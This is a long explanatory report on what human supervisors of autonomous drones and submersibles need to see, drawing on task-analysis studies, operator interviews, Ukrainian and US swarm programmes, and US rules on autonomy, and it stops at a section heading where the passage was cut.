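# What human supervisors of highly autonomous unmanned vehicles need to know

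## From steering one vehicle to supervising several

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submersible or ground vehicle with nobody aboard. In the simplest arrangement, one person steers it remotely, usually with a hand controller and a video picture. In supervisory control, a person called a supervisor sets goals for one or more vehicles, watches software carry them out and intervenes when the work goes wrong. "Operator" is a broader term for anyone who works with the vehicle, whether by steering it, running its camera or giving it goals. Armed forces, survey firms and ocean scientists use both arrangements, and a person who moves from steering to supervising needs different information.

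Suppose a reconnaissance drone has to photograph nine square kilometres of river valley within an hour. An operator who steers by hand constantly needs to know the drone's altitude, speed and distance from the next hillside, and a few seconds' inattention can end in a crash. With pre-set waypoints, the operator enters a list of positions and heights before take-off, and an autopilot flies the drone from each to the next. The operator now needs to know whether the drone is on course and whether the list still makes sense, because the autopilot will follow even a bad list exactly. A supervisor marks the valley on a map, sets the deadline and leaves the route to software, and then needs to know whether the drone will cover the area in time.

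Supervisors can estimate whether a drone will finish on time from how fast it covers ground. If the camera takes in a strip 200 metres wide and the drone flies at 15 metres per second, it covers 3,000 square metres a second and finishes an area of 9 square kilometres in 50 minutes, leaving out the turns. A wind that cuts its average ground speed to 12 metres per second stretches the job to about 62 minutes. Altitude, heading and battery voltage may all look normal while the drone falls behind. If the software forecasts a late finish, the supervisor may want to know why, and can find out from the speed and position data that the forecast replaced.

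*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, follows the engineer Thomas Sheridan in dividing the supervisor's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. For the flight over the valley, the supervisor plans by choosing the area and the deadline, and teaches by entering them along with limits such as a minimum height. The supervisor monitors and intervenes during the flight, and learns from it afterwards by allowing more time for wind on the next flight. How much the supervisor has to monitor and intervene depends on how well they planned the mission and instructed the vehicle.

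The supervisor's job also depends on which decisions the designers gave to the computer. Chen and colleagues adapt a ten-level scale of automation that Raja Parasuraman and others published in 2000. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person as necessary, at level 8 it informs the person only when asked, and at level 9 only if it "decides" to. The computer's authority to act is therefore much the same from level 7 to level 9, but the reporting changes. At level 10 the computer ignores the person. Chen and colleagues expect monitoring at that level to become a vigilance task, in which the person watches for long periods with nothing to do, and this can lead to complacency and errors.

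A single level of autonomy rarely describes a real vehicle. The US National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) notes that each of a mission's many activities may have its own degree of autonomy. Over the river valley, the software might hold altitude on its own, propose a new route for approval, and leave a person to decide whether the shape under the trees is a truck.

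### The crew and its merging roles

Crews of larger unmanned vehicles usually divide the work among three people, though job titles vary. A vehicle operator flies or drives the machine and monitors its fuel, engine and radio link. A sensor operator points the camera or tunes the sonar and interprets the images or sonar returns. A mission commander sets priorities, communicates with everyone outside the crew and decides how to respond to what the crew finds. Even the smallest drone needs up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to an Economist article published in The Straits Times as *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*.

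The case for merging the roles is that automation removes work from them unevenly. An autopilot takes over most of the vehicle operator's manual control, and recognition software takes over part of the sensor operator's search. The National Research Council lists what people must supply even to highly autonomous systems: objectives, rules of engagement, operating limits, help with launch and recovery, interpretation of sensor data, diagnosis of faults, management of time and fuel, and authority to use weapons. These tasks come from all three roles, but they arise intermittently and none occupies a person for a whole mission, so one supervisor could in principle do them all.

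Bursts of work can coincide. One vehicle's camera may pick up something ambiguous just as a second vehicle reports a fault and headquarters wants an answer about the first. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Joyner that tested a similar combination. Participants found and fired at targets while managing, steering or monitoring a ground robot, and occasionally handled messages from a simulated gun crew. Their performance fell when the tasks overloaded them. When the robot had some autonomy, they could concentrate on the harder work and step in only when necessary. That favours merging as long as the automation works without help, but each participant had only one robot, so the experiment can't settle fan-out, the estimated number of vehicles one person can supervise.

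### From sonar return to map marker

A supervisor in a merged job can't look at everything the sensors produce, so software condenses it. Raw data are sensor and navigation output that software has not yet interpreted, such as video, position fixes or sonar returns. The sonar on a mine-hunting submersible, for example, sends out pulses of sound and records when the echoes come back and how strong they are. Placed side by side, the echoes form a grainy picture of the seabed, in which a solid object typically appears as a bright patch with a dark acoustic shadow behind it. This picture is the raw sonar return, although electronics have already filtered it a little.

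Detection software then finds the patch, measures it and compares it with known shapes. The result might be a cylinder 1.8 metres long at a given position, with a 0.7 probability of being a mine. This result, which sonar crews call a classified contact, is processed data. Finally, the display shows a red marker labelled "possible mine" on a chart. The marker is a summary. A screen made up of such markers, status colours and alerts is a summary display, which shows the supervisor the software's conclusions instead of the data behind them.

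Each step loses information. The contact record may leave out that boulders of similar size surround the object. The marker also leaves out the 0.7, so a doubtful contact looks the same as a near-certain one. The marker is enough for a ship that only has to steer around the spot, because the ship will keep clear either way, but someone deciding whether to send a diver down needs the picture.

Declaring a channel clear is even harder. A supervisor can catch false alarms by checking the sonar image behind every marker, but a mine the software missed has no marker, so the chart gives the supervisor no reason to check that stretch of seabed.

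The National Research Council describes a US Navy programme in which an undersea vehicle passed conclusions along in this way. The vehicle used radio, electronic and video sensors to find threats on the surface. It sent the type, location and bearing of each threat to a submarine, which added them to the battle group's common picture. The Navy demonstrated this in April 2003.

### Situation awareness and how researchers measure it

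Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Most researchers use this three-level definition, which comes from the engineer Mica Endsley. In the river valley, a supervisor at the first level notices that the drone's speed over the ground has dropped to 12 metres per second. At the second level, the supervisor understands that the drone is behind schedule. At the third, the supervisor foresees that one end of the valley will still be unphotographed when the hour runs out.

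With a summary display, the supervisor can reach the second or third level without passing through the first. A supervisor who sees an amber "late" label gets the meaning and a forecast, perhaps without ever having noticed the vehicle's speed. This saves effort when the label is right, but if it is wrong, the supervisor has no observations of their own to check it against. People who have only watched automation may also be slower to detect trouble and take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

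Nobody can observe awareness directly, so experimenters rely on indirect measures. In the freeze method, the experimenter stops a simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the screens and asks questions such as which vehicle has the least fuel, which is off its plan and which will miss its deadline. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's log, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the method also tests memory. A supervisor of eight vehicles who knows exactly where to find each fuel reading, and sensibly doesn't memorise them, will score badly. Freezing also interrupts the work and is impossible on a real mission.

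The alternative is to ask questions while the work continues and the displays stay visible. The experimenter records whether each answer is correct and how long a correct answer takes, on the reasoning that a person with good awareness either knows the answer or knows where to look. This suits supervisors better, since much of their skill lies in knowing where to look. But a slow answer may mean that the person has lost track of the situation or is simply busy. Some versions address this by first asking whether the person is ready for a question and timing that response separately. Timing can't prevent the questions themselves from changing what the supervisor knows. A supervisor who is asked about vehicle 4's fuel will check it, which may fill the gap in awareness that the experimenter wanted to find.

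Self-rating is the cheapest method and the easiest to use after a real mission. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, people rate their understanding (U), the demand on their attention (D) and the attention they had available (S), and the score is U − (D − S). The formula mixes awareness with workload, so a calm shift can raise the score of someone who understood no more than before. More seriously, people can't report what they never noticed. A supervisor who missed a drifting submersible because the display stayed green may honestly give a high rating. A claim that a display "improves situation awareness" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure the researchers used.

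### Practice in late 2026

Most drones still need at least one person each. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) described the American model in January as requiring at least one trained operator per drone, who directs it constantly in all but the most basic tasks.

The clearest case of one operator regularly using several drones is cargo transport in Ukraine. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), a statement of 6 November, the operator marks an area on a map and the system plans routes for the whole group so that the drones don't collide. They take off one after another and fly without GPS, which makes satellite-navigation jamming less of a threat. The operator switches between them with a click in a single interface and takes manual control only in the final minutes. One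 person can fly several last legs by hand only if the drones arrive in turn, which the staggered take-offs presumably make possible. The operator therefore needs the information to supervise the drones for most of the mission and to pilot them at the end.

UNN's *Group control of drones has allowed the delivery of supplies*, which relays the same statement, names the 108th Separate Assault Battalion as one of the first units to make the switch systematically and reports that the number of loads the battalion delivered doubled in a month. The figure comes from the ministry itself, and extra drones or fewer threats in the air could also have contributed to the increase.

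Group control of this kind involves less autonomy than a swarm. Andriy Chulyk, head of the Ukrainian maker Sine Engineering, used the strategy game StarCraft to explain the difference in Focus' *В Україні навчилися перетворювати найдешевші FPV-дрони на "суперрозумні"*. A player who selects several units and gives them one order is exercising group control, while the computer opponent is closer to a swarm, whose members find targets and choose how to strike them.

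Combat units have used software that partly achieves swarming, with small numbers of drones. The Ukrainian outlet NV's *«Пятый уровень автономности». Руководитель Brave1 рассказал о прогрессе применения ИИ в дронах* relays a Wall Street Journal report of September 2025 in which an officer said his unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times. He usually flew three drones, and others had flown up to eight. At one stage the drones transmitted "too much data". The head of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster, told NV's radio station that swarm technology was not yet in mass use. Swarmer has tested its software with up to 25 drones. According to The Straits Times, some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the radio networks that link the drones are hard to scale up.

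Claims of larger numbers mostly rest on weaker evidence. Chinese state television has shown a system named Atlas and claimed that one person can control up to 96 drones from a single command vehicle. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* notes that everything known about Atlas comes from state media and state-affiliated experts, and that nobody has verified it independently. In the American "Swarm Forge" experiment of 8 January 2026, a leader drone and three attackers struck three simulated tanks. Auterion, the company behind the software, told Breaking Defense that a single operator designated the targets and left the rest to the AI. A short video of one staged attack shows that the sequence can work, but not how often it fails or what the operator would have seen if a drone had picked the wrong vehicle.

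The main American effort to put one person in charge of a mixed fleet is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which is still a competition among prototypes. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, opened the competition on 13 January with up to $100 million in prizes (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). It wants software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for vehicles of any make. One sample order in the guidance for companies was "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". The guidance, quoted by Breaking Defense, also assumes that the radio link will be intermittent and requires displays that realistically show the state of communications and what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control".

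On 19 November the US Department of War (the Defense Department) announced that the programme had advanced and promised to publish the results once the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators have tested the entries live and judged whether they lighten the operator's workload. Until the results appear, outsiders cannot tell how many vehicles a person handled or how well that person understood them.

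It is also unsettled whether supervisors will be specialists. Breaking Defense described the goal as a tool that an ordinary servicemember could use without special training. But in September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced new occupational specialties and career paths for autonomous warfare (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). A specialist might know what a strange sonar picture or a drifting position fix means and ask to see it, while a servicemember without that training would depend much more on the summary.

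## What the supervisor's tasks and duties require

Designers can use cognitive task analysis to decide what a supervisor should see. This method derives the information a job requires from the decisions it involves. Analysts usually begin by observing and interviewing people who already do the job, but few people yet supervise mixed groups of vehicles. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed a hybrid version for jobs that don't exist yet, which begins with a written scenario and the goals of the mission.

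In *Interface Design for Unmanned Vehicle Supervision through Hybrid Cognitive Task Analysis*, Macbeth, Cummings and colleagues applied the method's four steps to a mission in which one person supervises a cargo drone and two scout drones. The scouts look for a safe route and landing site, and the cargo drone then delivers or collects people or supplies. The first step is to divide the mission into phases and list the tasks in each. This mission had five phases, from receiving the assignment to returning to base, and 28 tasks.

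The second step is an event flow diagram, a flowchart of what the operator may have to do. Every block has a code (P for a process, D for a decision, L for a loop), so a designer can trace an item on the display back to the blocks that require it. The diagram for the cargo mission had 91 blocks.

In the third step, the analysts draw a decision ladder for each difficult decision. A ladder alternates between questions to work out and the knowledge that results. To decide whether a suitable route exists, the operator first sets constraints, such as how close the cargo drone may pass to hostile forces. The next rungs cover each route's safety (obstacles, weather, places to divert to) and efficiency (flight time, fuel). The operator can then rank the routes and confirm one. A traditional ladder doesn't show whether a person or a computer does each step. Macbeth and colleagues added a symbol for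 steps where a person would need a computer's help because there are too many variables to weigh under time pressure.

Finally, the analysts turn the blocks of the flowchart into situation-awareness requirements at three levels: perceiving, understanding and anticipating. For route safety, the operator should see hostile forces, weather and obstacles, understand whether the route is still safe, and anticipate how an unsafe route would affect the schedule. The analysts derived 50 of these requirements for the cargo mission. The designers combined them with the requirements from the ladders to decide what the screens should contain.

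### MIT's requirements for a ship-based operator

The method can reveal needs that nobody would find by listing a vehicle's instruments. *Cognitive Task Analysis for the LCS Operator* (Scott and Cummings, 2006) examines a future operator aboard a Littoral Combat Ship, a type of US warship designed for coastal waters. The operator supervises four submersibles and relies on a drone to relay their messages. A submersible surfaces, scans the shoreline and sends the ship any image that its recognition software has flagged. If the drone is out of range, the submersible waits and tries again at its next scheduled check-in. The operator therefore needs a timeline that shows when the drone will probably be available and how uncertain those times are, which no instrument on the submersibles could supply.

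*Information Requirements for MCM and ISR Missions* (Massie, Nehme and Cummings, 2007) extended the scenario to more kinds of vehicle and work. A special-forces team has to land deep inside a bay. Unmanned vehicles map the harbour floor, find and destroy mines, watch for threats, and protect the ship and the team. The analysis concentrates on mines and surveillance, and doesn't assume a fixed fleet. One mission might use three submersibles, two small drones and a surface boat.

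For most of the mission, the operator works through a loop of imaging and monitoring, which involves checking for new images, judging their quality and content, following the vehicles' paths and schedules, and looking for areas that no vehicle has covered. Depending on what they find, the operator may move to one of four other loops: neutralising a mine, monitoring a target, reallocating a vehicle or replanning a path. An alert about a vehicle's health or a possible target can interrupt any of these loops, but the operator may postpone dealing with it.

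From the flowcharts and ladders, Massie and colleagues derived 135 information requirements in 15 groups. Seven groups apply throughout the mission:

| Group | What the operator needs throughout | What the operator needs only in some conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle location | Positions of friendly and neutral vehicles and of targets; uncertainty of vehicle positions; which vehicles are of the same type | |
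| Geographical boundaries | Land, hazardous areas, areas of interest and no-travel zones; uncertainty of their boundaries | |
| Vehicle coverage | Past and future tracks; area the sensors have covered; waypoints, including any that a vehicle may miss | |
| Communications | Range and schedule of the link; uncertainty of the range; chance of a lag; past conversations | During a connection: its duration, its chance of success and whether it has dropped. During a lag: its probable length and ways around it |
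| Tasking orders | Mission-wide orders, sorted into done, under way and still to do; new orders | The same for local orders, once the operator starts on them |
| Schedule | Full mission timeline; time allowed for each task area; schedules of the operator's vehicles | |
| Vehicle details | What each vehicle can do; its general health; the condition of its equipment | Limits, if the vehicle may exceed them; notice of new images, where they come from and how uncertain they are |

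Each of the remaining eight groups applies only when a particular situation arises. One covers alerts, one covers returning from an interruption, and six cover specific activities, such as identifying a possible mine.

Designers can easily overlook what operators need when they return from an interruption. An operator who has spent ten minutes dealing with a mine has stopped following everything else, and a display that shows only the vehicles' present state won't tell them what they missed. Massie and colleagues propose that the display show how long the interruption lasted, which orders changed, which alerts the operator postponed and which waypoints the vehicles missed. It should also recap the operator's last tasks and suggest what the operator would probably have done next.

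The 135 entries are not all distinct facts. Some recur under different conditions, such as the likelihood that an enemy could target the operator's own vehicle, and others are functions, such as the ability to change a target's status. More importantly, Massie and colleagues use "operator" for the whole team that supervises the vehicles, whatever its size, so their list doesn't show whether one person could take in all the information.

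### From a late vehicle to the data behind the decision

An operator may have to decide whether to reroute a submersible that is falling behind on its way to a waypoint. Massie and colleagues' replanning flowchart and table of situation-awareness requirements connect each question in this decision to particular data, though they drew no decision ladder for it.

| Question for the operator | Data the operator needs |
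|---|---|
| Is the vehicle keeping to its schedule? | Its schedule and path, and how the two connect; boundaries on the map; the uncertainty of its position |
| Is it fully capable? | Possible solutions for a partly disabled vehicle, with help in choosing one |
| Can a shorter route avoid the no-travel zones? | Waypoints, path, schedule and zone boundaries, with the uncertainty of the boundaries |
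| Could another vehicle go instead? | Positions of vehicles with similar functions; tracks and schedules of all mission vehicles on request |
| Can the ship send the new route now? | Coverage, strength and schedule of the link; the chance of a lag; a warning if the message is too large |
| Has the vehicle received it? | Confirmation that the transmission succeeded |

The operator can also keep the route and, for example, negotiate a later deadline. If no permitted route is short enough and no other vehicle can go, the operator has to consult the people with a stake in the mission. They can accept a trip through the no-travel zone, or send the vehicle around it and accept that it will miss some targets. The task ends only when the vehicle has received the new route, because if the operator only redraws the route on the map, the submersible may keep following the old one.

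Nearly everything in this table is processed data. An operator can tell that a submersible is late without a sonar image, but a "late" label alone omits the uncertainty of its position, which the operator needs for the first question. If the submersible travels at 2 metres per second and its position is uncertain by 300 metres in either direction, its arrival time is uncertain by two and a half minutes either way, so a vehicle shown as two minutes late may be on time. Rerouting it through a narrow gap between two no-travel zones could then create an unnecessary danger.

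The operator needs quite different information to judge whether an object is a mine. Massie and colleagues list the images and sensor data, the object's coordinates, earlier images of the object and its surroundings, and a database of known mines with their pictures and data signatures. The operator should also be able to ask a vehicle for a different or clearer image. After a vehicle has tried to destroy the mine, the operator needs new images to judge whether it succeeded. In this analysis, identifying an object requires something close to the raw data, whereas processed data are generally enough to establish where a vehicle is and when it will arrive.

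The same decision can require different data for different tasks. Massie and colleagues use the same decision ladder for judging whether a target is a threat, whether the operator is hunting mines or watching the harbour. For a suspected mine, the operator compares the object with known signatures. For a suspicious boat, the operator also needs to know how it has been behaving and where it will probably go next. A single "threat" symbol for both would hide the evidence that distinguishes them.

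### What a person must know about an unmanned aircraft

MIT's analysts worked forward from an imagined mission, while three researchers at the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, started from people flying real drones. *A Decomposition of UAV-Related Situation Awareness* (Drury, Riek and Rackliffe, 2006) argues that the usual definition of situation awareness is too broad to help a designer. A person may know exactly where a drone is above the ground but not know that it is about to hit another aircraft. Rating that person's awareness "good" or "poor" doesn't help a designer decide what to add to the screen.

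They therefore divided awareness into parts. A person must know where the drone is, and where it will be shortly, in relation to points on the ground, the terrain, other aircraft and any targets. The person must also know the weather near the drone, its health, its settings, such as which camera is in use, and its mission and how far it has got.

The list also includes the drone's logic, or how its programming makes it respond to different conditions. For example, a drone may fly home automatically if it loses contact with its ground station. Someone who sees it leave its course and can't reach it by radio will interpret that correctly only if they know about the rule. Supervisors also need to know how far to trust the drone, meaning how likely it is to carry out commands correctly and send back accurate data. In the version of the list for several people and several drones, this judgement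 applies to each item separately. A supervisor might have good reason to trust a drone's reported position but not its battery reading.

The 135 requirements don't include wind or weather, unless a storm counts as a hazardous area. In MIT's list, Drury and colleagues give weather its own entry because strong wind or a thunderstorm can force a drone to change course or land at once. The omission comes from the scenario, not the method, since Macbeth and colleagues included weather when they used the same method for the cargo drone. It shows how much the result depends on what the analysts imagine at the start.

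#### Breakdowns in Desert Hawk training

Drury and colleagues checked their list against observations from a ten-day course for seven US Air Force trainees, none of whom had flown a drone before. The trainees were learning to use the Desert Hawk, a battery-powered foam aircraft that weighs about 3 kilograms and usually flies itself between waypoints. One person supervised the flight from a laptop and another watched the camera picture. The researchers recorded "breakdowns", times when trainees had trouble completing the mission, and asked what the pilot had not known.

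Their summary has ten entries. Three are weather-related crashes, and in one of them the pilot had no wind speed reading. In a fourth, a control surface stuck, and the pilot didn't know how the autopilot would respond or whether to trust it to cope. In another, a drone kept circling instead of flying on to its last waypoints, and the operator didn't realise it was stuck. A circling drone's instruments can all look normal, so only someone who knows what the drone should be doing next will notice the problem.

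Several breakdowns came from the display. One pilot zoomed in so far that the map became pixelated, and chose a landing zone on top of a building. Trainees often steered one of the cameras the wrong way because a mirror reversed its picture and the interface didn't make clear which camera was in use. During a night flight with two drones, each screen showed only its own aircraft, so the trainees shouted questions and ran across the room to avoid a collision.

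In the last entry, two screens often disagreed about altitude and gave wrong information about GPS, which left the pilots unsure where the drone was and how well it was working. A summary display that merged the two readings into one number would remove the confusion, but it would also hide the pilots' only sign that one of the readings was wrong. Software that merges readings should at least report when they conflict.

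These observations are better evidence that missing information causes trouble than a derived list is, because the trouble happened. They still don't prove that supplying the information would have prevented it, and Drury and colleagues say some of the problems would have occurred anyway. A light foam aircraft may crash in a gust even if the pilot knows the wind speed. The trainees were also beginners, and the researchers looked only at flights that went wrong, so they didn't count how often pilots with the same gaps in their knowledge finished a flight without difficulty.

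#### Different roles

The list also varies with a person's role. Drury and colleagues compare drone operators with air traffic controllers and with the pilots of nearby crewed aircraft. Operators need every item in full. Controllers need to know which drone is which, where each one is and will be, the weather near it, and how far they can trust that information. They need only some information about a drone's health, logic, mission and progress, for example when a fault forces it to land immediately. Nearby pilots need full information only about the drones' identities and how reliable the information is. They need the rest only where it affects their own flight.

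A supervisor who replaces a drone's crew needs to know everything on the operators' list. Apart from reliability, the list has eight kinds of item, so a supervisor of eight drones would have up to 64 things to know, each more or less reliable. The actual number is smaller because identical drones share the same logic and drones that fly close together share the same weather. But every drone adds its own position, health and progress to track, and these are the items that change from minute to minute.

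### What experienced operators ask for

Experienced operators can help decide which of these items should always be on the screen. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) reports interviews from 2012 with 27 people who had experience of unmanned systems. They came from the US armed forces and industry and worked with vehicles ranging from small boats to the Reaper, a large armed drone. Twenty-two had been vehicle operators, 19 sensor operators and 11 mission commanders, and many had held more than one role.

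Six of the experts helped draw up a matrix of the work. Its rows are the roles of today's crew, which a future supervisor and the automation would share. Its columns are four kinds of task: monitor, detect, assess and decide. In the vehicle operator's role, for example, the person monitors the vehicle's condition, detects an abnormal engine temperature, assesses how serious it is and whether they can fix it, and decides whether to carry on or bring the vehicle home. The sensor operator does the same for image quality, and the mission commander for events that affect the whole mission.

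Thirteen experts from a commercial drone company then marked who does each task today and who should do it in about 20 years, choosing from five categories that run from fully human to fully autonomous. In the first category, for example, the person finds abnormal readings unaided. In the second, software reports every abnormal reading and the person decides which ones matter. In the third, software selects some of them for the person to approve or dismiss. In the fourth, the software acts on its selection unless the person dismisses an alert in time. In the fifth, the person can't review the selection. A supervisor in the last two categories could need access to the rejected readings to tell whether the software is choosing badly.

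The experts classed nearly all of today's tasks as done entirely by humans. For the future, they would give automation a large part in detecting and assessing problems with vehicles and sensors. They wanted people more involved in choosing what to do, in most of the mission commander's work, and in events more critical to the mission.

The interviewers may have encouraged this division. They told the experts that a human supervisor would always be critical and that automation should assist people, not replace them. They also gave examples of what future software might do, including detecting anomalies and changes. An expert who assigned detection to software and decisions to people was partly repeating what the interviewers had said. The division is still a useful starting point for a design, but the interviews are weak evidence about how work should be split between people and software.

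The final group, eight trainers from a US Air Force drone school, considered what a supervisor would need to know about an anomaly that software had detected. They consistently wanted to see its general type and severity immediately. They were willing to ask for other details, such as exactly how long the problem had lasted and how long it would continue. This is one of the few direct answers from operators about when a summary is enough.

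The arrangement depends on the supervisor having a reason to ask. Two submersibles might both report a communications fault of medium severity, one expecting to recover in 20 seconds and the other in ten minutes, when both must turn within a minute to avoid shallow water. Only the second needs help, but the labels are identical. A rough category such as "recovers before next turn" would be more useful than either the severity alone or a precise duration. Current alerts can have the same flaw, as with the Reaper's altitude warning, which looks the same whether or not the aircraft will correct itself.

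Cook and Smallman also learned that operators were using dry-erase markers on their screens to mark important indicators and write down starting values, so they could compare later readings with them. The operators had to keep this history themselves because a display of current values doesn't show whether 80 degrees is steady or has risen from 60 in the last five minutes.

#### Pilots' accounts from 2025

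More than a decade later, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues found the same need when they interviewed nine pilots of medium and large unmanned aircraft for *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025). Five were serving in the Royal Air Force and four worked for companies. Each described one occasion when they intervened in automated flight and another when the system intervened or called on them to intervene. The researchers adapted a method that Parnell, Fischer and colleagues had used with six drone operators in *Trustworthy UAV relationships*. The method covers how a person's knowledge, actions and surroundings shaped a decision, and when they did or didn't trust the aircraft.

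In three of the nine cases where the pilot stepped in first, the aircraft had a developing fault that the system had not yet reported. Warnings typically appear when a reading crosses a threshold, so a pilot who relies on them can miss one that is steadily worsening but still within limits. The pilots wanted to see trends. One described a display that already plotted readings over time, but others had to compare current numbers with the values they remembered as normal.

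Pilots also had trouble with old data that looked current. An altitude reading that stays at 3,000 metres may mean that the aircraft is flying level or that the reading stopped updating two minutes ago. In four of the nine cases in which the system acted first, the air data sensors, which measure such things as airspeed, had failed. Such a failure can leave a pilot with plausible but doubtful figures. One pilot remembered wondering, "What's lying to me? What's not lying to me?"

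Grindley and colleagues made 11 recommendations. Displays should show trends before a reading reaches its failure limit, report old or incorrect data, and show the safe range so that pilots don't have to remember it. Designers should also consider using sound or touch, because a pilot on the ground can't hear the engine change or feel the aircraft shake. Others concern fatigue, the position of critical information on the screen, and training. Pilots should learn how the automation behaves as different parts fail, which resembles the "logic" entry in Drury and colleagues' list.

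These accounts describe real interventions, so they are more informative about present needs than predictions about a future job. However, the researchers asked for events that hadn't ended in a crash, so the sample leaves out cases in which the available information may have been worst. More than half of the interviews were with Reaper crews. All nine pilots worked alongside other crew members, whereas a supervisor may have to handle several vehicles alone. A trend graph that helps one crew with one aircraft might become hard to use with eight aircraft.

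#### How much to show all the time

Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) of the German Aerospace Center deal with that problem by hiding most of the detail. In *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, they worked with fighter pilots on a display for managing several drones from a cockpit. They used an abstraction hierarchy, which breaks a system down from its overall purpose to its physical parts. The top level is the mission's expected chance of success. The second level covers compliance with the objectives and the level of risk, and the third splits these into factors such as timing and the risk to the drones. The two lowest levels cover physical functions and parts, including engines and hydraulics.

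The display always shows the top three levels, and the pilot can call up the other two. This conflicts with MIT's list, which puts the condition of each vehicle's equipment on the screen throughout the mission. The difference may be partly because a fighter pilot has another aircraft to manage and may have only seconds to spare for the drones, while MIT's ship-based team works mainly on its unmanned vehicles. The German design also relies more on software to connect a physical fault with its effect on the mission. If a hydraulic leak doesn't change the predicted risk, a pilot looking at the top three levels has no reason to open the hydraulics page.

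Neither group has shown that its choice produces better decisions. Ernst and colleagues had not yet tested their display with fighter pilots when they published it, but displays with the same kind of icons had produced good results in earlier simulations with airline and drone pilots.

### How far to trust a list of requirements

All these methods rely partly on guesses about the future supervisor's job. Cook and Smallman accept that current users can't say definitively what it will involve, because they don't know the future missions or vehicles and have little experience of relying on automation. But they argue that the underlying work will remain. Someone or something will still have to notice a failing engine and decide whether to bring the vehicle home, and experienced people know what can go wrong in doing so.

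That argument works better for some tasks than for others. A Reaper pilot knows a great deal about engine faults but may never have had to decide which of six vehicles to attend to first, or work out why a group of drones has exchanged tasks. These tasks arise when one supervises several autonomous vehicles, so an analysis based on today's crews could miss them. A scenario written by analysts can include them, but the analysts may overlook practical matters, such as wind, that someone who has crashed a foam aircraft would probably remember.

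The codes in an event flow diagram let a designer check why an item is on the list and remove it if the decision behind it disappears, but they can't reveal a decision that the analysts never thought of. One way to look for such omissions would be to run the scenario with experienced operators and add faults the analysts hadn't planned for.

Even a complete list wouldn't show that each item improves performance, and every item takes time to read. If a supervisor has six vehicles, checks five readings for each and spends two seconds on a reading, a full round takes 60 seconds. Adding a sixth reading for each vehicle makes the round 72 seconds, so a fault can go unnoticed for 12 seconds longer. The new reading has to be useful enough to justify that delay. Software could check it instead and report only exceptions, but then the supervisor depends on the software to recognise them.

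An experiment could settle whether supervisors need a particular piece of information, such as the uncertainty of each vehicle's position. Two groups of supervisors would run the same missions, and only one group's display would show that information. The researchers would compare how often each group rerouted a vehicle that was on time, how often it missed one that was late, and what happened to the other vehicles in the meantime. Macbeth and colleagues designed their display before the planning software that would support it. They left a similar test of this whole approach, comparing it with the usual practice of designing the software first, to future work.

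Without such tests, agreement between different kinds of study is the best guide. Massie and colleagues concluded that supervisors need to know how uncertain the data are. Drury and colleagues observed trainees struggling with displays that contradicted each other, and the pilots in 2025 described readings that they couldn't trust. The case for showing the age and reliability of data therefore rests on much more than a single imagined mission. Showing the history of a reading has similar support, from the operators who used markers and the pilots who wanted graphs. Keeping every vehicle's equipment status permanently on the screen has much less support, since the MIT and German designs differ on this.

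### What rules add

Supervisors may need some information to comply with rules, even if no mission goal requires it. Grindley and colleagues note that in many countries the law still requires a person to command an unmanned aircraft. That person is legally responsible for it and may have to intervene. A supervisor can hardly meet that duty without knowing when something has gone wrong, even if the software predicts that the mission will succeed.

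Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main United States policy on autonomous weapons. Its January 2023 edition requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive excludes unarmed vehicles, such as a submersible that only maps a harbour.

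These requirements cover the quality of an interface and largely leave its contents to the designer. For example, a green icon and a page of engine readings both count as feedback on a system's status. Working out which of them would let an operator exercise judgment over a particular attack takes an analysis of the decision much like MIT's. The display guidance for the Pentagon's vehicle orchestrator competition is more specific, but it applies only to the entrants.

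In the US, section 107.35 of the Federal Aviation Administration's regulations bars a person from acting as the remote pilot in command of more than one small civil unmanned aircraft at a time. The agency can waive this limit if an applicant shows that the operation would be safe. The section doesn't list what the pilot of several aircraft must see, so an applicant has to make the case for a particular display and operation.

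Drone makers can also use general standards for designing controls and displays, such as the US military's MIL-STD-1472H. Grindley and colleagues found no published evidence of how often manufacturers do this. They expected any such work to be limited and informal, because most of the companies are small and develop their aircraft quickly. They suggested that regulators consider directing manufacturers to use suitable methods.

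## Why raw sensor and navigation data may not reach the supervisor

A vehicle may collect all the data its supervisor requires but deliver only a fraction of it. The rest may be in the vehicle's memory, on another unit's server or behind a menu on the supervisor's screen, or the vehicle may never have stored it. A supervisor who doubts a sonar contact needs to know which of these is the case, because data behind a menu can be opened with a click, while data in a submerged vehicle may take hours to arrive.

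### What fits through an acoustic link

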